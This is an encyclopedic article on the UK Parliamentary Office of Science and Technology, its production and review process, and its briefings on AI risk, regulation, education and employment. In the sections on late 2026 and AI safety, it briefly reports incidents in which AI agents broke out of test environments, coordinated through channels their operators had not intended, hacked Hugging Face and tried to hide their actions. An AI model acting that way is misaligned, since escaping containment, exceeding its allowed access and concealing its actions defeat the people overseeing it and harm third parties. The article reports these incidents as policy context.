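# The UK Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) and its briefings on artificial intelligence

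## What POST is and how it produces a briefing

The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) is a small, politically impartial research team in the UK Parliament that serves both the House of Commons and the House of Lords. It mainly writes short, referenced briefings on subjects where the research evidence is new or hard to follow. Since 2023, it has published several on artificial intelligence (AI).

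A group of parliamentarians founded POST in 1989, after members had pressed for more research capacity for several decades. It started as a charitable foundation outside Parliament. Parliament began to fund it in 1992 and made it permanent in 2000. *The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology*, by POST's head (Bennett, 2026), is the fullest account of how the office works today. It lists 13 permanent staff, of whom eight work on research and three on contact between Parliament and universities. Mutebi (2025), a POST adviser, gave a total of 16 people without separating permanent posts from temporary ones. POST can produce roughly 30 major briefings a year with so few staff because about 30 PhD students, the POST fellows, work there for three months each year on outside funding and do much of the research and drafting.

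POST is in the same part of the Commons administration as the House of Commons Library, a larger research service. The Library handles quicker work, such as briefings for debates, help with constituents' problems and thousands of confidential questions from MPs each year. POST takes on slower projects, and the questions it answers are mostly about its own recent publications.

POST's main product is the POSTnote, a briefing of up to 3,600 words plus a summary. *Artificial intelligence (AI) and employment* (2025) is number 757 in the series. POST defines a POSTbrief as a detailed briefing that answers a more urgent research need. A rapid response, such as *How is artificial intelligence affecting society?* (2024), is a short article on a fast-moving area of research. POST also publishes Rapid Evidence Assessments, which it writes with university researchers after a comprehensive search of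 academic databases. The procedure below is for POSTnotes, and shorter formats use parts of it.

### From a suggestion to an approved project

MPs, peers, their staff and the teams that work for Parliament can all suggest a topic. POST adds each suggestion to a longlist, together with ideas from its own staff and its Board, and then asks Parliament's other research teams whether anyone is already doing the work and who would use it. After that it ranks the proposals on four criteria:

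- how far the briefing would help parliamentarians to scrutinise the government, represent people and make law;
- whether the timing is right, and in particular whether Parliament would have the briefing before some important development;
- how much POST's way of working would add, for example because the topic is complex;
- whether the Commons or Lords library has published similar research or plans to.

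POST staff take the resulting shortlist to the POST Board, which meets about once a quarter. The Board consists of MPs and peers in rough proportion to party strength, experts nominated by the national academies, and senior officials. POST's *About our board* lists the Commons Librarian and the head of policy research in the Lords among the officials. The Board is advisory. Under POST's *Editorial policy*, the authors and the Head of POST choose the topics, "sometimes in consultation" with the Board and parliamentary colleagues, and they alone decide what goes into a briefing. An MP on the Board can argue against a project or ask for a different angle, but the policy gives no member a veto.

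A project called "Future of artificial intelligence (AI)" completed these steps and appears in POST's *Future research* as approved work dated 28 July 2026, one of eight projects with that date. Its questions concern which models are coming, what they will be able to do and how safe they will be. The project has a clear case on usefulness, timing and complexity, but it is less clear that it avoids overlap with the Library's work. On 12 October, while the project was still pending, the Library published *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), an introduction to the risks of AI and their governance. It covers part of the same ground, though POST's questions also include the abilities of models that do not exist yet.

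After announcing a project, POST opens a public call for contributors, usually for six to eight weeks. Its Knowledge Exchange Unit, the team that deals with universities, promotes the call to every higher education institution in the country. Contributors fill in an online form about their expertise and the evidence they think relevant. Some projects attract so many people that POST sets strict word limits and has automated most of the process. POST warns contributors that it may go back to only a few of them, for an interview, more information or a review of the draft. The process was less formal in October 2024, when the unit's *New opportunities for the research community to engage with Parliament* (2024) invited researchers to email a POST adviser a few paragraphs, with links to their most relevant papers. Two of the six POSTnotes then open to contributors were about AI, one on mental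 health and one on energy security.

### The 13 weeks

The fellow then joins, and the formal production of the POSTnote begins. A permanent member of staff supervises. Bennett gives this timetable:

| Week | Work |
|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Fellow and supervisor settle the scope and review the literature |
| 2 to 5 | Fellow interviews experts and stakeholders, 15 at most |
| By 8 | Fellow and supervisor finish the first draft |
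| 8 to 10 | Two colleagues from POST, the Library or a committee review it, and the authors revise |
| From 10 | External reviewers have ten working days to comment |
| 13 | The Head of POST and a professional editor make the final check |

The literature review is meant to give the fellow a basic understanding of the topic, bring out the broad themes and produce a list of people to interview. It is modest by academic standards and not intended to be exhaustive. The material includes submissions from the public call, parliamentary and government reports, key academic papers and press articles. A specialist librarian sometimes runs a search before the fellow arrives.

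The briefing depends heavily on interviews. The fellow asks academics, companies, public interest groups, civil servants and parliamentarians about the evidence, definitions and the scope of the briefing. If 15 interviews are too few, the fellow groups similar people into roundtables. The choice of interviewees matters more than usual for a briefing on the newest AI models, because a handful of companies hold much of the knowledge about those models.

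Briefings must also be short. POST's template allots about 300 words to the introduction, 600 to background and 600 to the policies of the government and the opposition parties. That leaves 2,100 words for the key issues, or 300 each if there are seven. The summary, of 300 to 600 words, has to make sense by itself, since many members will read nothing else.

Authors may end a briefing with a table of "policy considerations", the main factors a parliamentarian might weigh, but they must not add conclusions or recommendations from POST. This is because POST works for members of every party and needs their trust. Bennett cites research showing that legislators are more likely to use evidence when they know and trust whoever supplies it. If a briefing came down for or against, say, a new AI law, members who disagreed would be less likely to read the next one. Making recommendations is the job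 of select committees, the cross-party groups that examine a department or subject and report to the government, and they can draw on a POSTnote when they do so.

The policy risks creating a false balance, in which an outlying view gets the same weight as the established one. *How researchers in UK Parliament engage with academic research* (Maisuria, 2025) describes this risk, drawing on a survey of 47 staff in Parliament's research service and 19 interviews. Some of these researchers tried to stay impartial by setting different academic viewpoints side by side. POST tells its authors to use the most robust evidence and also to describe a range of perspectives, but leaves them to judge how much room a minority view deserves. On AI risk, a PhD student and a supervisor will find this hard to judge in a few weeks, because experts disagree about both the size and the nature of the dangers.

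### What "peer-reviewed" means

POST describes its briefings as peer-reviewed. As at an academic journal, people who know the subject read the draft before publication and the author has to deal with their comments, but the reviewers and their task are different.

POST sends its draft to a large group of reviewers, including people with a stake in the subject. The group includes the POST Board, the relevant government department or regulator, every contributor whom the briefing mentions by name or institution, and others, including academics, who represent the different sides of the question. POST asks them to comment only on accuracy, impartiality and focus, and it lists external reviewers at the end of the briefing if they agree. Mountcastle (2020), a former fellow, had to deal with comments from more than 35 reviewers on a single POSTnote and found this by far the hardest part of the job.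 A journal editor, by contrast, typically picks two or three specialists who have no stake in the paper and often stay anonymous. They examine the methods and can advise the editor to reject the work.

The roles can overlap. The Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW) contributed to the POSTnote on AI and employment and reviewed the draft. The published briefing cited the institute's report on automation, its index of how ready UK regions are for new technology and its survey of 5,000 workers. A journal would treat this as a conflict of interest, but it is normal at POST. It also has a clear advantage, because the institute is best placed to notice if a briefing has misreported its survey.

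This kind of review should be good at catching misquoted findings, loaded wording, outdated accounts of government policy and the omission of a whole side of the debate. With 35 readers from different sides, someone will probably point out a slanted paragraph. The process is much weaker at catching faults in the underlying research. Nobody reruns an analysis, and reviewers have ten working days and a brief limited to accuracy, impartiality and focus, so they have little reason to ask whether a cited study was sound. An organisation reviewing a passage on its own work has even less reason to ask. Reviewers also cannot easily catch an error that the whole field shares.

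Parliament uses these briefings to scrutinise the government, but the government is also among the reviewers. The safeguard is that reviewers only advise. POST states in its editorial policy that a briefing may not reflect the views of its contributors or reviewers. The Head of POST has the final say, so no outside editor can reject a briefing.

POST's procedure is still demanding by the standards of parliamentary research. According to UK Parliament's *Ways to engage with Parliament*, staff of the Commons and Lords libraries "may" ask academics to review a briefing, whereas external review is a fixed stage at POST. The parliamentary researchers in Maisuria's study were keen to get academic work through an intermediary such as POST because it gave them some assurance of quality. POST helped to host that study, but the finding is consistent with the researchers' reports that they had little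 time to judge academic papers themselves.

### POST's own use of AI

POST and the Library have a joint statement on AI, which POST publishes with its editorial policy. The statement commits them to having people research, draft and review all the work and decide what to include. Staff may use AI tools to find information, refine drafts or improve accessibility, and the two services take full responsibility for everything they publish.

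POST's largest use of AI so far came before any drafting, in a horizon scan it ran in early 2024. The scan consulted outside experts on issues that Parliament may face in the next five years. Anne Adams, an Open University professor on a fellowship in Parliament, led it with Jonny Wentworth, POST's climate and environment adviser. According to POST's *Horizon Scan 2024* (2024), parliamentary staff and experts at more than 60 universities and colleges submitted 2,903 topics through an online tool from the Open University. POST divided the topics among 12 broad "missions". AI then grouped the topics in each mission into ten themes, using prompts developed by the Open University. Parliamentary staff checked the themes and the evidence behind them, wrote them up as short articles, and sent them to university researchers for review.

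The 12 missions had ten themes each, making 120 themes with an average of about 24 submissions per theme. POST says the tool made a larger and more inclusive consultation possible, and 13 people probably could not have sorted nearly 3,000 submissions by hand alongside their other work. But the clustering also shaped the result. Every mission ended up with ten themes, however varied its submissions were, and an unusual idea could disappear into a large cluster. Staff who checked that the finished themes made sense might not have noticed what was missing. The published overview gives no error rate for the clustering, and POST promised a fuller account of the method later.

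POST also uses AI in smaller ways. Fellows hold interviews online where they can, partly so that software can transcribe and summarise them. POST has also experimented with using AI to review interview notes and summarise its longer briefings. These trials affect the text that members read more directly. Many readers stop at the summary, so one that leaves out a qualification could mislead them. The promised human review helps only if the reviewer checks the summary against the original.

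### Production time and the speed of AI

Bennett says a briefing usually takes three to six months to produce. The stages fit that range. If a call for contributors runs for six to eight weeks and the 13 weeks follow directly, a briefing takes 19 to 21 weeks, or between four and five months. On that schedule, a project listed on 28 July 2026 could not appear before about 8 December, so "Future of artificial intelligence (AI)" was not late when it was still on the list of future research on 26 November.

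AI models change a good deal in such a period. The most widely used measure of this comes from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do. It pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, records how long they take, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's "time horizon" as the length of task, in human working time, at which the model is likely to succeed half the time. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

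If the trend holds, the horizon grows over *t* months by a factor of 2 to the power *t*/3.6. The government has cited a slower rate for cyber security. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026), as AI minister, cited figures from the government's AI Security Institute and told Parliament that the length of cyber security tasks that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that most recent models were well ahead of that trend. The table applies both rates to the life of a briefing.

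| Time elapsed | Growth at 3.6 months per doubling (Kinniment and colleagues) | Growth at 5 months per doubling (Narayan) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 weeks (last interviews to publication) | 1.4 times | 1.3 times |
| 3 months (shortest production time) | 1.8 times | 1.5 times |
| 6 months (longest production time) | 3.2 times | 2.3 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | 5.3 times |

The rate of growth in time horizons looks fairly solid, but what a doubling means is less clear. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, although the horizons of individual models were much less certain. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recomputed the horizons of 26 AI models on 228 tasks and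 showed that equal multiples are not equal steps in difficulty. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR's tasks are also mostly in software, machine learning and cyber security, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR found that models do worse on messier work. A threefold rise in the time horizon therefore does not make a model three times as useful to a school or a hospital.

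This problem affects some parts of POST's AI briefings more than others. An explanation of how a model learns, or of what data protection law requires, may stay accurate for years. A sentence about what the best current models can and cannot do may be wrong on the day of publication if it rests on an interview from week three. The external review is a late chance to correct it. After publication, POST does not normally update its briefings with new information, though it will correct factual errors and may consider an update when resources permit. This makes the last row of the table the most awkward, since a member preparing for a debate may well pick up a POSTnote that is a year old. "Future of artificial intelligence (AI)" is more likely than most to become outdated because it is about what future models will be able to do.

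POST already produces rapid responses, which are faster because they skip some of the checks. With the Commons Library, it is also developing short evidence syntheses that it would write with outside experts. POST has co-written articles with academics before, including one on psychedelic-assisted therapy for addiction. The current project is meant to test whether a standard procedure can maintain POST's quality at greater speed without extra resources overall. An expert co-author already knows the field, which would save most of the weeks a fellow spends learning it. But experts also bring their own views, and on AI safety the people who know most often have strong views or an employer with a stake in the subject. In a POSTnote, the 15 interviews and wide external review dilute any single view, but they are also the slow stages.

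The Rapid Evidence Assessments seem less suited to this problem. They start from academic databases, and Maisuria's interviewees complained that journal review can take months, by which time Parliament may have moved on. Much of the evidence on new AI models first appears on the websites of companies, government institutes and groups such as METR.

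## What the general briefings say about AI, its risks and its regulation

POST published four general pieces on AI in ten months. POSTbrief 57, an explainer, came out on 14 December 2023, and POSTnote 708, which covers policy, came out on 9 January 2024. The rapid response on AI and society followed on 2 May, and an article on AI regulation, part of the horizon scan, on 7 October. POST does not normally update its briefings, so each piece is best read as a record of its publication date.

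### How AI works and what can go wrong

In the explainer *Artificial intelligence*, POST adviser Devyani Gajjar (2023) borrows a definition of AI from a March 2023 government policy paper, since experts have not agreed on one. It describes AI systems as "adaptable" and "autonomous". An adaptable system, once trained, often finds patterns and connections that its programmers did not foresee. An autonomous system can make decisions without a human's intent or continuing control. Both properties describe ways in which people can lose track of what a system is doing, although Gajjar uses them only to define AI.

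Most of the explanation concerns machine learning, in which software finds patterns in sample data, builds a model from them and applies the model to new data. Gajjar describes several ways of training such a system. Developers can label the data, for instance as pictures of cats or dogs, and test whether the system labels new pictures correctly. They can leave the data unlabelled and let the system find its own groupings, as when an online shop recommends products that other customers bought together. In reinforcement learning, the system receives positive values for the behaviour its developers want and negative values for the rest. OpenAI used this method to reduce inaccurate and harmful answers from ChatGPT.

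A foundation model is a machine learning model trained on so much data that developers can easily adapt it to many tasks. A large language model is a foundation model for text, often with a billion or more parameters, the values it learns in training. It generates text by predicting which words are likely to go together. Gajjar defines generative AI as AI that produces text, images, audio, video or other media in response to a prompt. Gajjar repeats the government's definition of frontier AI as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The most advanced models keep changing, so any list of examples soon goes out of date. POST's online glossary for its AI briefings still lists ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as examples, although Google dropped the Bard name in 2024.

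Gajjar attributes recent progress to more data, more computing power, investment and new algorithms. The model behind the first public version of ChatGPT was trained on 300 billion words of internet text. A foundation model released in 2020 used 600,000 times as much computing power as a notable model from 2012. Some of the reports Gajjar cites express doubt that computing power can keep growing at this rate past 2030, because of cost, scarce chips and the difficulty of managing so many processors.

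Several of the explainer's concerns stem from how the models work. A model that predicts likely words cannot check whether they are true, Gajjar writes, so it sometimes produces plausible errors, known as hallucinations. These errors do more damage because people tend to favour automated advice. Large models use billions of artificial neurons to make a decision, so it may be impossible to know how they reached it. A person harmed by the decision may not know what went wrong or who is liable. Generated images and video also make disinformation easier to produce. Watermarks are one proposed remedy, but they can be easy to remove from text.

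Other concerns are about how companies build the models. Only a few companies can afford to develop the largest models, and the supply of specialised chips is vulnerable to disruption. One study estimated that training GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, used 1,287 megawatt-hours of energy, about as much as 477 average UK households use in a year. Gajjar also reports criticism of the pay and conditions of workers in Kenya who filtered toxic material for ChatGPT.

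Extreme risk gets very little space. The phrase "potential existential risks" appears in a list of nine possible harms, with a footnote about human extinction and the collapse of civilisation, and again in the passage on unexplainable models, where Gajjar refers readers to the coming POSTnote. Gajjar also mentions that some experts think releasing frontier models openly could help people attack national infrastructure.

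The explainer has less than a page on expert disagreement about whether, how and when artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence could be achieved. AGI is a theoretical AI that would match or exceed humans at most cognitive tasks, while superintelligence would surpass humans in most domains. Microsoft researchers claimed in 2023 that some new language models had "more general intelligence" than earlier ones. Others disputed this, and some experts thought AI could not learn abstract concepts. The passage does not mention that experts also disagree about how dangerous such AI would be.

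Gajjar ends that page with a list of factors that will shape future risks, including geopolitics, ownership and safety measures. The list comes from *Future Risks of Frontier AI* (2023), by the Government Office for Science. The office also argued there that a frontier model could be risky without being an AGI, because the risk depends on what the model can do and how people use it. It set out five scenarios for AI in 2030 as well. Gajjar left out the argument and the scenarios, which would have been more useful to a legislator than a dispute about whether superintelligence is achievable.

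### Law and policy options in January 2024

POSTnote 708, *Policy implications of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), covers the policy questions that Gajjar had postponed. Its key points list implications for security, privacy, transparency, liability, labour rights, intellectual property and disinformation, as well as both risks and benefits for democracy. POST credits Ansh Bhatnagar with both this briefing and the later rapid response.

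Gajjar (2024), a magazine article in *Artificial Intelligence*, gives some of the evidence behind this list. An algorithm that allocated healthcare in US hospitals was less likely to refer Black people than equally sick White people. Deepfakes once took skill and time, but generative AI has made it easier for anyone with basic IT skills to make them. Gajjar's examples of benefits include better diagnosis, new drugs and help for voters in understanding manifestos.

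The account of the law is brief. In January 2024 the UK had no dedicated AI legislation, although data protection, equality, human rights and intellectual property law restricted how people could use AI. The government was also introducing legislation on automated vehicles and data protection. Its "pro-innovation" approach, announced in March 2023, left AI mostly to existing regulators and laws. It gave those regulators shared principles to consider, such as safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and redress. For example, the data protection regulator might examine how a recruitment tool handles personal data, but no regulator is responsible for the underlying model. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of UK policy from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes the approach as governing AI at the point of use while avoiding direct regulation of the technology.

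POST also reports proposals for going further. The key points attribute the first three below only to "some stakeholders", but other sources identify some of the supporters:

- Mandatory impact assessments, which would make organisations examine the likely effects of an AI system.
- Bans on certain uses. In April 2024 the Trades Union Congress, a contributor to the POSTnote, published a draft bill with one such ban. The TUC wanted to outlaw emotion recognition in high-risk decisions where it might harm a worker.
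- A right to human intervention for people who challenge an AI decision. The TUC's bill would have given workers and jobseekers a right to have a person reconsider any high-risk decision.
- More staff, expertise and funding for regulators, a response to concerns that they were not equipped to regulate AI.
- Help for workers to retrain. In a later article, POST cited the POSTnote for this proposal and named its supporters as some academics, think tanks and technology trade associations.

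The key points name no opponents, though the obvious one was the government, which had decided ten months earlier to rely largely on existing law. The missing names matter to a member who reads only the summary, because a trade union and a technology company could both favour "impact assessments" and mean quite different things by the term.

The key points mention neither frontier models nor extreme risks, and the word "safety" appears only in the list of principles for regulators. Less than a month before, Gajjar had referred readers to this POSTnote for information on existential risk, but a member who read only the summary would have found nothing on the subject.

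The contributors may help to explain this emphasis. POST thanked 19 people by name, including three from the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, two from Mozilla and two from Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind. None came from the government's AI Safety Institute, then about two months old, or from a centre that studies catastrophic risk. The emphasis also fits an older pattern. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, worries about catastrophic risk from AI began to appear in the UK around 2012, while discussion of regulation was about bias and discrimination.

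### What POST added later in 2024

The rapid response of May 2024 mostly adds examples. POST describes an experimental Amazon system for ranking CVs that favoured men's because it had been trained on a decade of hiring data biased towards men. Amazon reportedly scrapped it. POST also reports civil liberties groups' backlash against plans to let police facial recognition search the passport photo database.

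The most useful addition concerns copyright. In February 2024 the government announced that rights holders, AI developers and the Intellectual Property Office had failed to agree on a voluntary code. By the end of April, select committees in both Houses had called for government action. Safety measures appear only in the closing lines, as one of several things that will determine how society benefits from AI.

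In its October 2024 horizon scan article, POST notes that AI challenges regulators in many areas and that countries are taking "divergent approaches", and asks how the UK should regulate AI. The question was relevant to Parliament because the Labour government elected that July had promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models.

### What has changed by late 2026

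Gajjar's explanation of machine learning has lasted best. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the MPs and peers on the Joint Committee on Human Rights, uses nearly the same words. It also repeats the concern about models whose results nobody can explain.

The description of what AI can do has aged much worse. Gajjar's main example of AI acting independently in the world was a robot, and POST's glossary has no entry for AI agents, systems that carry out a task by themselves. In 2023 the Government Office for Science thought agents would need better reasoning, planning and memory before they could do more than basic tasks without human oversight. In September 2026 Narayan told Parliament about agents that had worked for hours or days with little or no further human involvement. One exploited a previously unknown vulnerability to break out of an isolated test environment.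 In another case, hundreds of agents coordinated for several days through channels their operators had not intended.

Gajjar's statement that language models cannot tell whether their output makes sense now looks too absolute. An agent that works for days and exploits an unknown flaw must be able to recognise at least some of its failed attempts. Models still hallucinate, though, and Rough lists inaccurate outputs among the problems developers try to reduce before release.

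POST's statement that the UK has no dedicated AI legislation was still broadly right in October 2026. Rough reports that the government had not introduced its promised law on the most powerful models. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 now lets it make regulations on AI safety, particularly on harms from illegal AI-generated content, but the government had not used this power. The March 2023 principle also still applies. Narayan wrote in an answer of 28 April, included in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that regulation of almost all AI should happen "at the point of use".

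The law firm Stephenson Harwood notes that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 revised the data protection rule on automated decisions, so anyone who uses POSTnote 708 on that subject should check the newer text. The proposals for stronger rules have also gained support from the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which called the law "patchy and confused" and found that no single body coordinates the regulation of AI. The committee asked for an AI bill, a new regulator and bans on the most dangerous uses. It also wanted whoever is best able to prevent harm to be responsible for doing so, and objected that developers could too easily pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems.

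The institutions have changed more than the law. Gajjar describes the AI Safety Institute as a new body for testing emerging types of AI. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025, and it still tests models before and after release. Gajjar also refers throughout to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which no longer exists under that name. Since July 2026 the Minister for AI, who attends Cabinet, has worked in both the Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

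### AI safety now

POST still had a gap in its coverage of AI safety in late November 2026, because it had not yet published "Future of artificial intelligence (AI)". Until that briefing appears, the Library's *AI safety* is the closest alternative from Parliament's research services.

Rough defines AI safety as ways of reducing potential risks from AI, and also gives the government's definition, which covers both accidental and deliberate harm. Rough describes two approaches to safety. The technical approach aims to ensure that a system is reliable, secure and follows instructions, and mostly tests it in research settings before release. The sociotechnical approach also examines the setting where people will use the system. A diagnostic tool could pass its laboratory tests and still be unsafe in a hospital whose patients differ from those in the test data.

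Rough makes many of the same points as POST on bias and transparency, but says more about misuse and loss of control. AI can make large-scale cyber attacks quicker and easier to stage, and could help someone develop a biological weapon, such as an engineered virus. Commercial systems usually have filters to prevent this, but they can fail. Rough also includes an argument that POST left out, that a superintelligent system might threaten humanity's existence if it did not share human values and people could not control it. Rough presents this as a continuing debate, and reports that governments and major developers have discussed slowing AI development.

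That debate is also much more prominent in Parliament than it was in 2023. In January 2026, according to Westminster Brief, the government told the Lords that experts still disputed both the definition of superintelligence and whether anyone could achieve it, which is almost exactly Gajjar's position two years earlier. But in May, Westminster Brief recorded a Commons question to Narayan about warnings that advanced AI could pose existential risks comparable to nuclear or biological threats. By December the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, was warning that AI could develop faster than humans can control it, according to PoliticsHome's *Where Are The Political Dividing Lines Being Drawn On AI?* (2026).

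The best evidence on loss of control so far comes from the incidents of summer 2026. Rough cites an OpenAI model whose agents escaped a test environment, hacked into the machine learning company Hugging Face and tried to hide what they had done. Narayan told Parliament that all the incidents happened during testing or development, sometimes with safeguards deliberately reduced, and that existing best practice and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented them.

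This is only partly reassuring, because one of the incidents happened at the AI Security Institute, so the minister was partly judging the government's own work. If the state's specialist testers did not have adequate controls, an ordinary business may not have them either. Narayan also acknowledged that the affected organisations had all met their jurisdictions' cyber security standards, so meeting those standards did not protect them.

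The government has committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI biosecurity and one to build capacity to respond to incidents involving AI agents. The institute is restricting internet access in its tests and will monitor them in real time. Narayan said the government would also consider stronger protections in its cyber security guidance and a forthcoming statutory code. None of these measures requires a developer to show that a frontier model is safe before releasing it.

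In the summary of *AI safety*, Rough explains current risks and governance but does not forecast future models, leaving that to POST. A single forecast would be risky because the capability claims of 2023 became outdated so quickly. In July, Aldane (2026) reported in *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* that the Government Office for Science had produced five scenarios for officials to test their policies against. POST could similarly set out several plausible levels of capability for Parliament and describe the evidence on safety for each. This would also suit its rule against recommendations, since members could compare the scenarios without POST deciding which was right.

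## What the briefings say about particular uses of AI

Since January 2024, POST has published at least a dozen pieces on particular uses of AI or closely related subjects, six of them between 20 May and 27 August 2026.

| Title | Type | Date | Question or subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of artificial intelligence in education delivery and assessment | POSTnote 712 | 23 January 2024 | How can teachers and learners use AI? |
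| Technologies and artificial intelligence in the workforce | Horizon scan | 7 October 2024 | Efficiency, retraining and blurred work-life boundaries |
| Artificial intelligence: education and impacts on children and young people | Horizon scan | 7 October 2024 | How should education use AI, and should people learn about it? |
| AI in mental healthcare (two notes) | POSTnotes | 2025 | One on opportunities and delivery, one on ethics and regulation |
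| Artificial intelligence (AI) and employment | POSTnote 757 | 23 December 2025 | How do workplaces use AI, and how does it affect jobs and conditions? |
| Digital targeting web | Rapid response | 20 May 2026 | A plan to make the armed forces' targeting more precise and lethal |
| Artificial intelligence for cyber resilience | Rapid response | 8 June 2026 | How can AI help, and what are the threats? |
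| Facial age estimation | Rapid response | 16 July 2026 | How accurate is it, and what are the legal and ethical issues? |
| Digital sovereignty | POSTnote 777 | 19 August 2026 | Control over the technology a country relies on |
| The impacts of screen and AI use on children and young people | POSTnote 778 | 20 August 2026 | What are the benefits, risks and effects on development? |
| What impact does AI have on children's learning in schools? | Rapid response | 27 August 2026 | Effects on skills, thinking and inequality |

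The Commons Library had published its own briefing, "Digital sovereignty", on 6 March 2026, according to the Parliamentary and Scientific Committee's *Science in Parliament* (2026). POST presumably expected a review of the research to add to the Library's account of the policy.

### Education

In January 2024, the debate about AI in education was mostly about teachers' time and cheating. *Use of artificial intelligence in education delivery and assessment* (Felix and Webb, 2024) reported a government survey of more than 10,000 staff in English state schools, in which 72 per cent of teachers called their workload unacceptably high and 66 per cent spent less than half their working hours teaching. AI could take on some of the other work, such as writing quizzes, emails and seating plans. In November 2023, 42 per cent of more than 9,000 teachers told a survey app that they had used AI for school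 work at least once. A year later, the figure in another survey was half (Hansard, 2025). It was less clear how much time this saved, because somebody has to check what the AI has written.

Cheating was the more urgent problem. Researchers had shown that generative AI could pass some school and university assessments. Software that claims to detect AI-written text was often inaccurate and could lead to false accusations against honest students. Felix and Webb therefore described several ways to change assessment, and each had a drawback:

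- Supervised, handwritten exams would prevent the use of AI, but the Quality Assurance Agency, which monitors standards in higher education, was among those who saw them as a backward step that could make exams less accessible.
- Oral exams test understanding directly, but they take a long time and the first students can tell the others what came up.
- Observed practical tasks, common in medical training, may only suit subjects with a practical side.
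- More specialised assignments and more help with writing could reduce misuse, but would not rule it out.

Researchers had assessed teaching tools in only a few studies, and most of the available information came from the companies that made them. The policy considerations in the POSTnote largely concerned this shortage of evidence and schools' lack of preparation. People in the sector wanted independent evidence on products, more training, better equipment and clearer law on pupils' data. Only 23 per cent of UK teachers felt ready for a classroom that used AI, and one company's report found that half of England's secondary schools lacked reliable wifi. The campaign group Defend Digital Me questioned whether companies had any lawful basis for training AI on children's data, while others warned that strict limits could stop the tools from improving.

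By August 2026, researchers had more evidence of benefits. Sandra Leaton Gray, a professor at the UCL Institute of Education, wrote the rapid response for POST. The most consistent results are for generative tools that give pupils feedback. These tools can improve engagement in lessons and some aspects of literacy, particularly writing and language learning. A review of 45 studies also found that teaching pupils about AI can improve their understanding of it. But the results vary with age, subject and teaching method. Leaton Gray concludes that AI is more likely to amplify a school's existing teaching, good or bad, than to transform it.

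The studies are still mostly small and short. Many rely on participants' own reports, and few took place in English schools. Felix and Webb had reported fears that pupils would lose writing and critical thinking skills, and more than two and a half years later nobody had followed schoolchildren for long enough to find out. The position in the United States is similar. Barnard, Fesler and Loeb's *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools* cites a 2025 survey in which 54 per cent of middle and high school students used AI for school, but still describes the causal evidence as small. POST's caution therefore seems to reflect the research and not just its house rules. Longer studies would help, although schools would have stopped using some of the software by the end of a five-year study.

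The 2026 response does not cover cheating, detection software or teachers' workload, so a member preparing for a debate on exam reform would still need the earlier POSTnote, which dates from when ChatGPT was little more than a year old. Felix and Webb reported proposals in that note, while Leaton Gray ends the response by asking what long-term research the country needs, how the government can ensure that schools buy effective tools, and what AI could do for pupils with special educational needs.

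POST reports conflicting evidence without taking a side, as in Leaton Gray's passage on "cognitive offloading", which means handing mental work to a tool. Children develop reasoning and self-control by repeatedly working through difficult tasks, so a pupil who gives those tasks to AI may get less practice. But some studies suggest that AI can encourage reflection when teachers use it for questioning, feedback and redrafting. This may work better if pupils have to challenge what the AI produces. Leaton Gray says there is not enough evidence to tell whether regular use has lasting effects.

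A member who reads the briefing will learn that neither technology companies nor campaigners against AI in schools have proof for their claims, and that how a teacher uses the tool probably matters more than whether the school has it.

But the two sides have different kinds of support. The worry is mainly inferred from how children develop, while the case for benefits comes from short classroom studies. Presenting them side by side makes them look like two evenly matched bodies of research. The response also gives no effect sizes, so a reader cannot tell whether the improvements in literacy were large or trivial. "Insufficient evidence" does not help a minister decide whether schools should wait, because that depends partly on which mistake would be worse. POST leaves that to Parliament as a question about balancing benefits and harms.

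### Work

POST's POSTnote on employment examines how UK workplaces use AI and how this affects job opportunities and working conditions. The Parliamentary and Scientific Committee's journal lists the briefing's main subjects as changes to tasks in different sectors, early-career workers, regional labour markets and algorithmic management (using software to assign, monitor or assess people's work).

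Two of the sources show why AI's effects on jobs and on working conditions need separate treatment. IFOW's survey of UK workers found that AI had increased the intensity of their work, while its regional index found that automation came with more job creation in regions better prepared for AI. AI might both create jobs and make them more tiring. Neither result alone proves cause and effect, though, because firms already under pressure may adopt AI sooner, and well-prepared regions probably have stronger economies anyway.

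In its October 2024 horizon scan article on the workforce, POST asked who would lose out from AI. According to some reports, automation was likely to make clerical jobs redundant, and women do most of that work. POST also warned that the employment benefits could differ between regions.

Estimates of how many workplaces use AI vary a lot. In the government's *AI Skills for Life and Work* survey, 31 per cent of 801 employers outside the public sector were using it in spring 2024. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) put the figure at about 12 per cent for late 2023, among businesses with ten or more employees. The surveys were only a few months apart, so the gap probably comes more from different samples and questions than from growth. By June 2026 the ONS figure had risen to 35 per cent, according to UKTN's *UK businesses use AI to support staff not replace them* (2026). *Major jump in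 tech adoption*, from the Institute for Social and Economic Research at Essex, reports that half of small and medium-sized firms now use AI.

Most firms that have adopted AI do not use it much. Among AI-using businesses with ten or more employees, ONS found that only 10 per cent used it extensively and 15 per cent said that more than half their staff used it daily in their work. The average number of AI technologies per business has changed little since 2023. ONS treats the figures on intensity of use as early indications, because the questions are new and large firms often did not know the answer.

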